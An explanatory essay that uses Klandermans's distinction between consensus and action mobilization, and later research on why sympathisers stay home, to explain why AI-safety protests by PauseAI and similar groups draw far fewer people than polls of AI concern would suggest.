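# Klandermans's consensus and action mobilization, and the small turnout at AI-safety protests

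## The two tasks of a protest movement and Klandermans's model of willingness to act

Any protest movement faces two tasks. Consensus mobilization is the effort to win support for its views and aims, and action mobilization is the effort to get people who may already agree to take part in a particular action, such as a strike or a march. The Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans distinguished the two in 1984 in *Mobilization and participation*, an article about trade union campaigns.

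Many people tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) worries them, but protests about it are small. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, and similar groups draw between a few dozen and about a thousand people to their protests. Klandermans's distinction offers one possible explanation, which is that campaigns or the news have led people to agree with the protesters, but nobody has managed to get them to protest. He developed the idea for Dutch factory workers.

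A movement can succeed at one task and fail at the other. Suppose a union wants a 35-hour week. It sends speakers to the canteens and hands out leaflets, and by spring nine in ten members think that the demand is fair and that a strike would be a proper way to press it. The union has succeeded at consensus mobilization. It then calls a one-day strike. Members who agree with the union still have to think about the lost pay, the foreman's reaction, and whether anyone else on their shift will walk out. If most of them go to work, the union has failed at action mobilization even though nobody has changed their mind about the 35-hour week, so another leaflet on why the demand is fair would do little good.

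The nine in ten are the union's mobilization potential, the people it could mobilize because they favour both its aims and its means. A worker who wants shorter hours but thinks strikes are wrong is not part of it. A sympathiser is anyone in the mobilization potential, whether or not they ever act.

Klandermans held this view for decades. In *Consensus and Action Mobilization* (2022) he wrote that without mobilization there will be no action, even where the demand for protest is high. His extreme case is a repressive state, where people may badly want to protest but have nothing to join, because organisers cannot use newspapers, radio or television and risk prison if they try.

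### Resources and free riders

Klandermans was responding to resource mobilization theory, then a leading approach to social movements in sociology. The theory starts from the premise that grievances exist nearly everywhere, so grievances alone cannot explain why people protest in one place and stay quiet in another. In the theory's best-known statement, *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald looked instead at where movements get their resources, how they deal with the media and the authorities, and how movement organisations interact.

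That approach explains a good deal about organisations but much less about the people they try to recruit. Klandermans complained that its theorists had nearly abandoned social psychology. A year before his article appeared, Jenkins (1983) had reviewed the approach in *Resource mobilization theory* and named a more sophisticated social psychology of mobilization as one of the two directions in which it should develop.

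The economist Mancur Olson had already analysed the individual's decision to take part. Protesters usually want a collective good, which everyone gets once it exists, including people who did nothing for it. An example is a shorter working week, which a company would hardly limit to the strikers. One person's participation also rarely decides the outcome. So a worker who doesn't strike keeps the day's pay and still gets the shorter week if the strike succeeds. Olson concluded that rational individuals will take a free ride. He thought that small groups escape the problem more easily, and that large organisations need special devices, sometimes coercive ones, to get people to contribute.

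Klandermans (2002), in *How Group Identification Helps to Overcome the Dilemma of Collective Action*, conceded that Olson's theory may satisfactorily explain why so many people stay at home. At best a minority of those who suffer an injustice ever protest about it. But he objected that the theory does little to explain why some people do turn up, and a useful model has to explain both groups.

### The three motives

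The 1984 model rests on expectancy-value theory, the idea in psychology that the attraction of doing something depends on how much a person values the results and how likely the person thinks they are. Klandermans treated willingness to take part as a weighted sum of three motives:

willingness = (w₁ × collective motive) + (w₂ × social motive) + (w₃ × reward motive)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ stand for how much each motive counts in the decision.

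The collective motive is the value a person puts on the shared goal, multiplied by their expectation that taking part will help reach it. Because the two are multiplied, a worker who badly wants a 35-hour week but considers the strike pointless has no collective motive to join it, and neither does a colleague who is sure the strike would work but is happy with the present hours.

The social motive is the expected reactions of people who matter to the participant, weighted by how much those reactions count. Approval from a close workmate may outweigh disapproval from a distant cousin. The reward motive covers other personal gains and losses: lost pay, time, the risk of trouble with the employer, the pleasure of a day out with friends. Both motives can be negative. Economists would call the goods in these two motives, which include Olson's special devices, selective incentives, because they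 depend on what the individual does, whereas everyone gets the shorter week.

Klandermans's main addition to expectancy-value theory concerns other people. A worker has to decide about Thursday before knowing what everyone else will do, and therefore has to guess. Klandermans split the expectation behind the collective motive into three parts:

- how many others will take part
- how likely success is if many do
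- how much one's own participation adds

The first and third can conflict. If a worker expects the whole factory to walk out, joining hardly seems necessary, which is Olson's free-rider problem. If the worker expects only five people to strike, the strike looks hopeless. The collective motive is strongest between these extremes, when the worker thinks that enough others will join for the strike to have a chance and that their own participation still matters.

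The following numbers are made up for illustration. All three weights are 1. The columns differ only in how many colleagues the worker expects to see outside the gate and, as a result, how much the worker expects to contribute to success.

| | Many others expected | Few others expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the goal | 10 | 10 |
| Expected contribution to success | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Collective motive (value × expectation) | 3 | 0.2 |
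| Social motive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward motive (personal costs) | −1 | −1 |
| Willingness | 2.5 | −0.3 |

The worker wants the shorter week equally in both columns, so an opinion poll on the demand would give the same result. Yet the worker strikes in one case and keeps working in the other.

Suppose everybody in a factory has these numbers. If they all expect a large turnout, they all walk out, and if they all expect a small one, nobody does. Either way the expectation turns out to be right, so a workforce can stay stuck expecting a small turnout without anyone being mistaken.

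How much a movement gains by making people care more about its goal depends on whether they already think that acting will help. In the left-hand column, doubling the value of the goal from 10 to 20 adds 3 points to willingness. In the right-hand column, the same change raises willingness only from −0.3 to −0.1, and the value would have to pass 25 before the worker joined in. Cutting the worker's personal costs from 1 to 0.6, say because the union pays part of the lost wages, would raise willingness to 0.1 with the value still at 10.

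The line between the two tasks is not sharp, though. A movement can campaign to persuade people that strikes work, just as it campaigns for shorter hours, and doing so raises the expectation rather than the value. The figure of 0.3 is far too high for what one person actually adds to a mass strike, but the model concerns beliefs, and people may well be thinking of what "people like me" can do together. This habit of thought becomes important later.

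### The test in the 1979 Dutch negotiations

Klandermans tested the theory on a union's mobilization campaign during the 1979 round of collective negotiations in the Netherlands, following the campaign over time. His archived dataset, *Participatie in een sociale beweging 1978-1979* (2013), covers union members at three sites of AKZO, a multinational chemical company, during the 1978–79 talks on wages and jobs. The polling institute NIPO interviewed the workers about what they knew and thought about the negotiations at each stage, how they stood towards the union and its particular demands and actions, and whether they were willing to let the union mobilize them. Klandermans could test the distinction between agreement and readiness to act because the interviews covered them separately.

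Shorter working hours were a central demand in several Dutch industries in that year's talks, and a hard one to sell. *Knollen voor citroenen* (1979), an article in the Dutch economics weekly ESB, predicted a fiasco. It argued that going from 40 hours to 35 might be pleasant for workers but would hardly reduce unemployment, which was the purpose of the demand. A union member who believed this could still want the free Friday afternoon but value the goal much less as a remedy for unemployment. So the unions needed consensus mobilization as well as action mobilization.

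Klandermans reported that the results supported the theory, with willingness to take part varying with the costs and benefits that workers perceived, including what they expected of others. A shorter Dutch article, *Machtsvorming in een conflict*, examines how readiness changes. Klandermans interviewed 108 unionized workers as a conflict approached, before and after the union tried to mobilize support for moderate and hard forms of action. Perceived ideological, social and material costs and benefits accounted for both the shift towards readiness and the forms of action the workers preferred. These three kinds correspond roughly to the collective, social and reward motives. The finding about forms of action means that a person can be ready for one action and unwilling to join another in support of the same demand.

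Later evidence supports the social motive in particular. Born et al. (2017) analysed a 2010 survey of 725 Dutch employees and found that support for taking part had a stronger effect on willingness to strike than support for staying out. They also found that union membership could substitute for the support of colleagues.

These results are good evidence that readiness varies with something other than agreement, but weaker evidence about what causes it. The workers themselves reported both the costs and benefits of striking and their willingness to act, and a worker who has already decided to strike may start to describe striking as effective and low in cost. Interviewing people before and after a campaign reduces this problem but does not remove it. Union members are also unusually easy to reach, because the union knows who they are and they see one another every day. In his 2022 article,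 Klandermans listed finding and reaching the people who want to protest as a crucial problem for organisers, and gave the workers in a company as a case where it is easy to solve. A movement whose sympathisers are scattered across a country has to find and reach them before any of the three motives can affect whether they take part.

### Identity, emotion and the limits of stated willingness

The obvious objection to the model is that it makes protest sound like something people do only for what they can get from it. *Why people protest* (Walgrave et al., 2010) cites Klandermans's 1984 article as the systematic account of instrumental motivation, in which people protest for what the protest may later bring about. It contrasts this with expressive motivation, where the act is satisfying in itself. People may march against a war because they are angry and want to show it, because they feel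 a duty to go, or for the thrill.

The reward motive already includes enjoyment, but it shouldn't be stretched to cover all of this. If every conceivable reason for acting counted as a benefit, no decision could contradict the model, and it would explain nothing.

By 2002 Klandermans had conceded that rationality was too limited a framework to account for participation, and he set out a theory with three core concepts. Injustice is moral indignation at how the authorities handle a problem. Efficacy is the conviction that collective action can change things without unreasonable sacrifice, and this concept retains most of the 1984 model. Identity consists of a "we" that suffers the injustice and a "they" that is responsible for it. He argued that people are more likely to protest the more strongly they identify with a group they think is treated unjustly.

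He supported this with three studies. Older people in the Netherlands took part in unions for the elderly more often if they identified with the elderly. Among South Africans, indicators of identification correlated with participation in peaceful protest. The third study, on Dutch farmers, is the most informative because it was longitudinal. Farmers who identified with other farmers were more likely to protest, and protesting strengthened that identification. Part of the correlation between identification and protest in any one-off survey of protesters may therefore be a result of the protest.

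People also don't automatically identify with a group they could belong to. In one of the Dutch studies, two thirds of the interviewees, all 55 or older, did not consider themselves elderly. A person can also feel old, or feel like a farmer, without seeing this as political. Klandermans argued that for an identity to become political, people must share a grievance, blame someone for it and come into conflict with an authority, and that this happens faster when the authority ignores them or cracks down.

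Other researchers have found that identity and calculation both matter. van Zomeren et al. (2008), in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, pooled the quantitative research and found medium-sized effects for injustice, efficacy and identity. Injustice that people felt emotionally had a stronger effect than injustice they only perceived, and politicized identity had a stronger effect than ordinary identity. An earlier study by Caroline Kelly and Sara Breinlinger, which Klandermans discusses, suggests that calculation matters more for people who identify weakly with the group. van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2013), in *The social psychology of protest*, added emotions and social embeddedness to grievances, efficacy and identification.

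In the worked example, identification adds a term to the sum that does not shrink when turnout looks poor. If it adds 1 point for a committed member of the group, that person's willingness in the right-hand column rises from −0.3 to 0.7, and they strike even when the strike looks hopeless. An ordinary sympathiser who has the same opinion of the demand but no such attachment stays at −0.3. The additions therefore leave the 1984 model largely intact for ordinary sympathisers, on whom a large turnout depends, and explain why a small crowd usually comes even when the model predicts that nobody will.

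The other weakness, which is harder to dismiss, is that both the 108 interviews and the 2010 survey measured readiness or willingness rather than participation. People can tell an interviewer they are willing to strike without giving up the day's pay that striking would cost them. Even those who mean it may fall ill, lose heart or never hear where to go. To see how much this matters, researchers have to ask people about their intentions and then check who came, as Klandermans and his colleague Dirk Oegema did with the Dutch peace movement in the 1980s.

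## Where sympathisers are lost on the way to a protest

In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Klandermans and Oegema divided the route to a protest into four steps. A person has to become part of the mobilization potential, be targeted by an attempt to mobilize them, become motivated to take part, and overcome any remaining barriers. Someone who fails at any one of these steps does not take part.

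| Step | What the movement has to do | How a person drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Win support for its aims and its means | Rejects the cause, or accepts it but dislikes demonstrations |
| Contact | Find sympathisers and tell them what is happening, where and when | Never hears about the protest |
| Motivation | Convince them that going is worth the cost | Hears about it and decides not to go |
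| Barriers | Help with transport, tickets or timing | Wants to go but falls ill or has to work |

Consensus mobilization covers the agreement step, and action mobilization covers the other three. The three motives in the 1984 model all belong to the motivation step, so they cannot explain why someone who never heard about a protest stayed away.

Contacting people outside a single workplace takes effort, and Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, described two ways to do it. The first is to use existing networks, such as churches, unions and political parties. This is easier because most members of an allied organisation probably sympathise and the organisation already knows how to contact them. But the ally may use the campaign for its own ends, or its leaders may refuse to help. The second way is to build a new network, which requires a few people willing to give a lot of time over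 a long period. Organisers tend to look for these people among their own acquaintances.

The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 shows how much an existing network can help to mobilise people. According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, the churches had a mass base among Black Americans that the older civil rights organisations lacked. Local clergy led the boycott, spoke for it from the pulpit and turned church meetings into mass meetings.

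Barriers to taking part depend on the action. One writer planned to take two small daughters to an anti-war march in Indianapolis in 2005, but the family stayed home because one of the girls developed a fever the night before. A whole summer of activism excludes many more people than a single march. Doug McAdam studied the volunteers of Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights project in Mississippi, and found that only 22% had full-time jobs, most of them teachers with the summer off, and only 2% were parents.

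### The demonstration against cruise missiles

Klandermans and Oegema applied the four steps to a mass demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. In their sample of the population, 74% opposed the missiles, but only 4% went to the demonstration. The other 70% shared the aim and stayed at home. *The Making of the White March* (Walgrave and Manssens, 2000) cites the same study as showing that 5% of those who agreed with the demonstration's aims took part.

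Some of the 70 may not have been sympathisers in the strict sense, because they opposed the missiles but disliked demonstrations. Any such person dropped out at the agreement step, although a poll about missiles would have counted them as a supporter.

A turnout of 4% also looks much better beside other protests. Klandermans notes that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. In European surveys between 2002 and 2010, 6–7% of people in 16 countries had joined a lawful demonstration in the previous twelve months. The peace movement drew more than half that share to a single event, yet about 19 in 20 of the people who agreed with it did not come. A large gap between agreement and turnout is therefore normal, even for a very successful protest.

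The steps multiply:

turnout = share who agree × share of those contacted × share of those motivated × share of those who overcome the barriers

For the missile demonstration, the first share was 0.74 and the product of the other three was about 0.054. If, for illustration, the shares for contact, motivation and barriers were equal, each would be about 0.38, and the 74 opponents in every 100 people would fall to 28, then 11, then 4. The organisers would have lost nearly all of them without an especially large loss at any one step.

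By the same formula, converting all 26 remaining people would have raised turnout only from 4% to 5.4%, even if the converts had been as ready to march as existing sympathisers. The real increase would have been smaller, because the last people to agree are unlikely to be the keenest. Doubling the share who got through any one of the later steps would have doubled turnout to 8%.

How the movement contacted people mattered a great deal. *Patterns of Mobilisation* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) reports that nobody took part unless the movement had targeted them. This is nearly true by definition, since people can't attend a demonstration they don't know about. Formal attempts, such as flyers, posters, stands and advertisements, reached more people than informal links, but informal links, meaning a personal connection to someone who planned to go, motivated people much more.

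According to *Micromobilization*, sympathisers also had to believe that the demonstration would have some effect, though not necessarily that it would stop the missiles. They thought it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race. In the 1984 model, someone with little hope of winning the main demand can still have a collective motive if they value a more modest result and think it likely.

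### Reasons that people gave for staying away

An organiser can't tell from the start and end figures for the missile demonstration which of the later steps to work on, but an American case gives a rough breakdown. In March 1979, more than 150,000 residents temporarily left their homes after an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Some residents then formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Walsh and Warland (1983), whose results appear in *Micromobilization*, found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part in the organisation's activities. The other 87% gave reasons that divide roughly among the four steps as follows.

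| Reason | Share of those who stayed away | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not know the organisation existed, or never received an invitation | 34% | Contact |
| Family and personal preoccupations, or economic pressures | 25% | Barriers |
| Opposed to joining any group, felt powerless, thought others could do it, cited social pressures, or found the issue too technical | 23% | Motivation |
| Disagreed with the organisation's tactics, or denied that the problem was serious | 10% | Agreement |
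| Other | 8% | |

A third of these people had had no contact with the organisation, although they agreed with its goals and lived near the plant. The textbook calls all 87% free riders, but only 5% gave the reason Olson's theory predicts, that others could do the tasks without them. The true figure may be higher, since few people like to say this about themselves.

Barriers are hard to separate from motivation. A parent who cites family preoccupations may have been unable to come, or may have decided that a meeting wasn't worth hiring a babysitter for. Stuart, Thomas and Donaghue (2018) criticise earlier research for attributing dropout to practical obstacles and a lack of access to protests, such as the distance a rural sympathiser has to travel. They argue that people can decide not to act for reasons of their own. If so, organisers who believe every excuse will hire coaches for people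 who wouldn't have come anyway.

### Nonconversion and erosion

A campaign lasts for months, and in that time people can move back through the four steps as well as forward. In *Why Social Movement Sympathizers Don't Participate* (1994), Oegema and Klandermans examined a petition to the Dutch government against cruise missiles. They asked people whether they intended to sign, checked several months later whether they still intended to, and then compared those who signed with those who did not.

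They distinguished two kinds of loss. Nonconversion occurs when a person who supports the cause does not become ready to act, does not stay ready, or is ready but does not act. Erosion occurs when a person loses support or readiness they had earlier in the campaign. The categories overlap, because someone who still opposes the missiles but no longer wants to sign the petition has lost readiness and has also failed to turn support into action. The petition figures allow a simpler division between people who changed their minds and people who still intended to sign but did not.

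*Micromobilization* reports that 18.2% of those who had intended to sign changed their minds. Of those who still intended to sign, 14.8% did not. So out of 100 people who said they would sign, about 18 dropped the intention, 12 kept it but didn't sign, and 70 signed.

Weak commitment to the campaign predicted both losses, but the social causes differed. People who changed their minds tended to lack support for signing among the people around them, while those who still intended to sign but never did tended to lack contact with others who had signed. An organiser could help the first group by keeping them in touch with people who agree with them. For the second group, it may be enough for a neighbour who has just signed to bring the form round.

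Signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, yet three in ten of those who intended to sign did not. A march takes far more time, so an even larger share of those who say they are willing to march probably won't. This fits the European surveys that Klandermans cites, in which about a quarter of respondents had signed a petition in the past year, roughly four times as many as had joined a demonstration.

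### Asking and passing it on

Few researchers have compared people who went to a demonstration with people who could have gone and didn't. This requires finding potential protesters before the event and contacting them again afterwards. Van Laer (2017), in *The Mobilization Dropout Race*, made this comparison for a national climate demonstration in Belgium, with data on 2,100 potential and actual participants. Personal networks and motivations played distinct roles at different stages of mobilization. The finding supports Klandermans's division of mobilization into steps, in a different country and for a different cause, decades after the missile campaign.

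Using American survey data, Schussman and Soule (2005) found that people rarely protest unless someone asks them to. Belonging to organisations raised participation only by making a request more likely. However, Lim (2010) showed that recruiters tend to ask people who are likely to protest anyway, so the effect of a request is real but smaller than it looks when people who were asked are simply compared with people who weren't. The same problem affects the Dutch finding about informal links, because people who care about disarmament tend to have friends who do too.

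A protest can't grow much beyond its organisers' acquaintances unless the people they invite also invite others. Walgrave and Wouters (2014) examined whether participants do this in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest*. They used postal questionnaires from 7,490 participants in 48 demonstrations in Europe, on causes from budget cuts to climate change. Of the 4,417 who had been invited and who answered the relevant questions, 26% had invited nobody else and another 34.5% had invited only one kind of person, such as friends or colleagues. Those who invited more widely were more determined to take part, had decided earlier, belonged to more associations and talked about politics more often.

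People invited by someone close to them also tended to invite fewer kinds of people themselves. Walgrave and Wouters scored the recruiter's closeness from 1, for an acquaintance or a fellow member of an organisation, to 5, for a partner or close family member. Each additional point was associated with 0.14 fewer kinds of people asked, or almost 0.6 fewer across the whole scale, compared with an average of 1.5. They suggest that someone who is going with a spouse or a good friend already has company and stops looking. But they could not rule out another explanation, that people with many acquaintances both receive more invitations from acquaintances and have more people to ask.

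Together with the Dutch results, this means organisers face a trade-off between persuasion and reach. Close friends are good at getting each other to come, but their invitations may not spread far beyond the group. Acquaintances carry the invitation into new circles, although most researchers think they persuade fewer of the people they ask. A protest that spreads only among close friends is likely to stay small even if nearly everyone invited accepts.

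These figures come only from people who turned up. They can show who does the recruiting, but not how many invitations failed.

### Action before agreement, and protesters without an organisation

The model assumes that people agree first and act later. The sociologist Ziad Munson found otherwise among anti-abortion activists, many of whom joined before they held firm beliefs on the issue. *Micromobilization* reports a similar pattern in interviews with 34 women activists. Only 8 had joined on their own initiative, while friends or acquaintances had recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends 3, and other relatives 10. Many of the women said they joined because of an ideological conversion, but most of these had converted after meeting other participants. People recalling why they joined may put the belief first because it makes a better reason.

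Other evidence suggests that some activists agree with a movement before they join it. Kristin Luker compared activists on both sides of the abortion debate and found that others had recruited most of the pro-choice activists, whereas pro-life activists had more often sought out the movement themselves. Those who sought it out presumably already agreed with it. Agreement probably comes before joining for some activists and after it for others, even within one movement.

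When people take part before they agree with the cause, their agreement is partly a result of contact. A friend brings someone to a meeting, and that person comes to care about the cause because of the people there. The mobilization potential is then larger than a poll would indicate, because the poll leaves out people who have no firm opinion yet but would come if a friend asked. People still need contact, motivation and freedom from barriers to turn up on the day, though their motive may at first be the friend's company. It is unclear how far this applies to large demonstrations, because Munson and Luker studied activists, whose involvement goes well beyond a single march. A newcomer also has more time to acquire beliefs over months of meetings than in one afternoon.

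Unaffiliated demonstrators raise a different problem, about the contact step. Walgrave and Klandermans report on surveys in eight of the countries where people marched against the coming war in Iraq on 15 February 2003. Overall, 50.8% of the marchers surveyed neither belonged to the organisations behind the demonstrations nor knew anyone who did. The share was about 62% in Britain and the United States. It was only 27% in Italy, but interviewers there had approached people on the train to Rome, where they were more likely to meet those who had travelled with an organisation.

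So a movement doesn't need an organisational tie to everyone it hopes will attend. The mass media did much of the mobilising for the White March, the largest demonstration Belgium had seen, by telling people about it and probably also by helping to motivate them. Even in the Dutch missile campaign, Hanspeter Kriesi (1988) found that participants more often came through countercultural networks in places where local organisations were weak. People with no ties to the organisers usually have ties to somebody else, and Walgrave and Wouters note that very few protesters come alone.

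The 2003 surveys left out everybody who stayed at home, so their figures do not show that organisations make no difference. Suppose nine in ten opponents of the war had no ties to the organisers. If only half of the marchers had none, an opponent with a tie was nine times as likely to march as one without. Ties may therefore greatly increase a person's chance of coming even when half the crowd or more has none.

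Not every movement can count on media coverage, either. Walgrave and Klandermans point out that journalists seldom urge anyone to attend a protest. They do report upcoming protests, particularly mass demonstrations in the capital on a subject already in the news. A march against an imminent war fits that description, but a gathering expected to draw fifty people usually does not, and its organisers have to find most of those people themselves.

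## How many people worry about AI and how many protest

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 by setting up a Discord chat server, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that by about June 2026 it had more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred people applying to volunteer each month, and that it had reached that size on less than $600,000 in three years. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the article is an appeal for money, so they have a reason to make the group look both effective and short of money. The French group, their example of what a national group can achieve, has a little over a hundred paying members.

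PauseAI asks for a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding international treaty. It holds marches and rallies, collects signatures and helps people email their representatives, and it forbids its members to break the law. Its leaders call protests "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency". By that standard a small turnout is a problem, because politicians can see how few people came.

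PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and its own approach, and the figures above do not cover it.

### What people tell pollsters

People who worry about AI may be worried about their jobs, their privacy or the end of the world, and they may or may not want AI development to stop. Poll results differ greatly depending on whether the question is about general concern, catastrophe, a pause in AI development or the country's most important problems.

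General concern about AI is common. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August 2026, and that the share who were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly four in ten US adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

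The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) surveyed adults in Great Britain between 3 and 28 June. It found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal. Worry about particular effects is more common. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026), based on fieldwork from April, reports that seven in ten people in the UK are worried about AI's economic impact.

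Fewer pollsters ask about catastrophe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. By contrast, *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), a post by a technology founder on the discussion forum LessWrong, says a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

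The post quotes those two percentages without the wording of either question, and a difference in wording could explain the whole fall. Two thirds of people might say yes when asked whether loss of control concerns them, and only a third might pick it from a list of their main worries, without anyone having changed their mind. The surveys would also need to cover the same countries to be comparable. Until someone compares the questionnaires, the figure is poor evidence that this fear has declined. Going by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, general worry was rising in Britain in September 2026.

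Support for slowing or stopping AI is also high, but it depends on which options the pollster offers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed on 17–23 February chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". People can think AI is advancing too quickly without wanting any particular policy.

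The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Many who back a pause would apparently accept something milder, which fits the CBS finding a year later that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

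The British poll question closest to PauseAI's demand is in a YouGov poll from early 2025, which Perrigo (2025) reported for TIME in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*. According to Slashdot's summary, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 60% of the 2,344 adults polled favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" models, and 87% backed laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with YouGov, reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

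None of these figures measures salience, which is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. When the ONS asked in June about the important issues facing the UK, the most common answers were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%). Someone can believe that AI brings more risks than benefits and still worry more about the heating bill. The survey took place before the public warnings in September, so AI may have moved up since.

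### Who came to the protests

The clearest figures on turnout over time come from London. A PauseAI protest there in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. In February 2026 PauseAI marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports an estimated 300 people at the march's peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes use the lower figure and call the march the largest AI safety protest up to then.

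Over the weekend of 12–13 September, the heads of large AI companies publicly warned about superintelligence. Euronews' *KI-Entwickler fordern Bremskurs, Sorge vor Kontrollverlust wächst* (2026) reported that AI developers were calling for a slowdown. This was very good publicity for PauseAI, which held a rally in Berlin within days, one of the first of its kind in Germany. The Walsroder Zeitung published *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets", 2026).

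Protesters also gathered outside Downing Street on 16 September. IBTimes UK's *10% Chance of Extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

A different group, Irreplaceable, organised the American protests of 20 October. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched the nonprofit in August, and it called a walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with rallies across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Fifty rallies of that size would have drawn about 1,200 people in total, but the other rallies may have been much larger or smaller.

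On 1 November, the day before a government summit on digital policy, PauseAI's German branch rallied at the Brandenburg Gate. The branch had 15 local groups by then and reported attendance of about 90 in its press release, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (PauseAI Deutschland, 2026).

The London march of 21 November, from the BBC to Downing Street, was probably PauseAI's largest. The news agency Anadolu reported "hundreds" of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a figure of around 1,000 without saying who counted, though the same passage relies on PauseAI's description of the march as its largest yet. Organisers tend to overestimate turnout, so 1,000 is best taken as an upper figure.

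| Date | Place and organiser | Turnout | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | A handful | PauseAI's leaders |
| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, Irreplaceable | About two dozen | KQED |
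| 1 November 2026 | Berlin, PauseAI Deutschland | About 90 | The organiser |
| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 | Anadolu; Mills |

Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds more through London on 5 December. That march should be counted separately, because its demands included state controls on the growth of data centres and many people could have joined it without wanting a pause.

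Turnout at the London protests grew more than tenfold in about a year and a half. In American polls that repeated their questions, hostility to AI rose by between a quarter and three fifths over roughly comparable periods. The countries differ and the London counts are rough, but a change in opinion of that size would not increase turnout tenfold unless something else had also changed.

### The ratio of marchers to supporters

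Britain has about 54 million adults. If 60% of them favour a ban on smarter-than-human AI, that is 32 million people, and a march of 1,000 drew about one in 32,000 of them, or 0.003%. With the 73% from ControlAI's poll, the ratio would be one in 39,000. If "hundreds" meant 500 marchers, it would be one in 65,000 on the 60% figure. Both polls date from 2025, but the ratio would still be tiny even if opinion has shifted a lot since then.

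The Dutch peace demonstration drew 4 of every 74 opponents of the missiles, about 1,750 times the British ratio. PauseAI would have needed 1.75 million people at Downing Street to match it.

Hardly any protest could meet that standard. If the Dutch sample was typical of the country, its 4% turnout meant roughly half a million people in one place. The Netherlands is also small enough for most people to attend a national demonstration as a day trip, and the movement had a single government decision to oppose, the one on the missiles. Researchers chose to study the demonstration partly because it was so large, and an ordinary march would have produced a much lower ratio.

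A march in Berlin on 12 September 2026 makes a fairer comparison. Nearly 100 organisations called it, for climate protection, social justice, anti-racism and democracy, and ntv's *Mindestens 18.000 Menschen demonstrieren für Zusammenhalt* (2026) reports at least 18,000 people. Germany has about 70 million adults. If all of them agreed with such broad aims, one in 3,900 of those who agreed attended. If only half did, the figure is one in 1,900. The London march's turnout rate was therefore between 8 and 17 times lower than that of a successful march by a large coalition, which is a wide gap but far smaller than 1,750 times. The gap within Berlin is wider, since the coalition drew 200 times as many people as PauseAI did at the Brandenburg Gate seven weeks later.

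March turnout also leaves out people who take easier actions. PauseAI's first campaign across national groups, ahead of an AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries and thousands of petition signatures. One person can send several emails, so the number of participants was lower than these totals, but it may well have exceeded the number who have ever marched with the group.

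### Why a worried person may not be a sympathiser

All these ratios count everyone who gave a certain answer to a pollster as a potential marcher. A movement's mobilization potential is a narrower group. PauseAI's includes only people who want a pause and also accept demonstrations as a way of getting one.

Many people who worry about AI do not meet the first condition, which is agreeing with the protest's goal. British concern centres on privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, and half of Britons use AI every week. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who use AI every day said they were worried about it. Someone who dislikes what a chatbot company does with personal data may want a stricter privacy law but not object to more powerful models. Others want development to slow down but would vote against stopping it.

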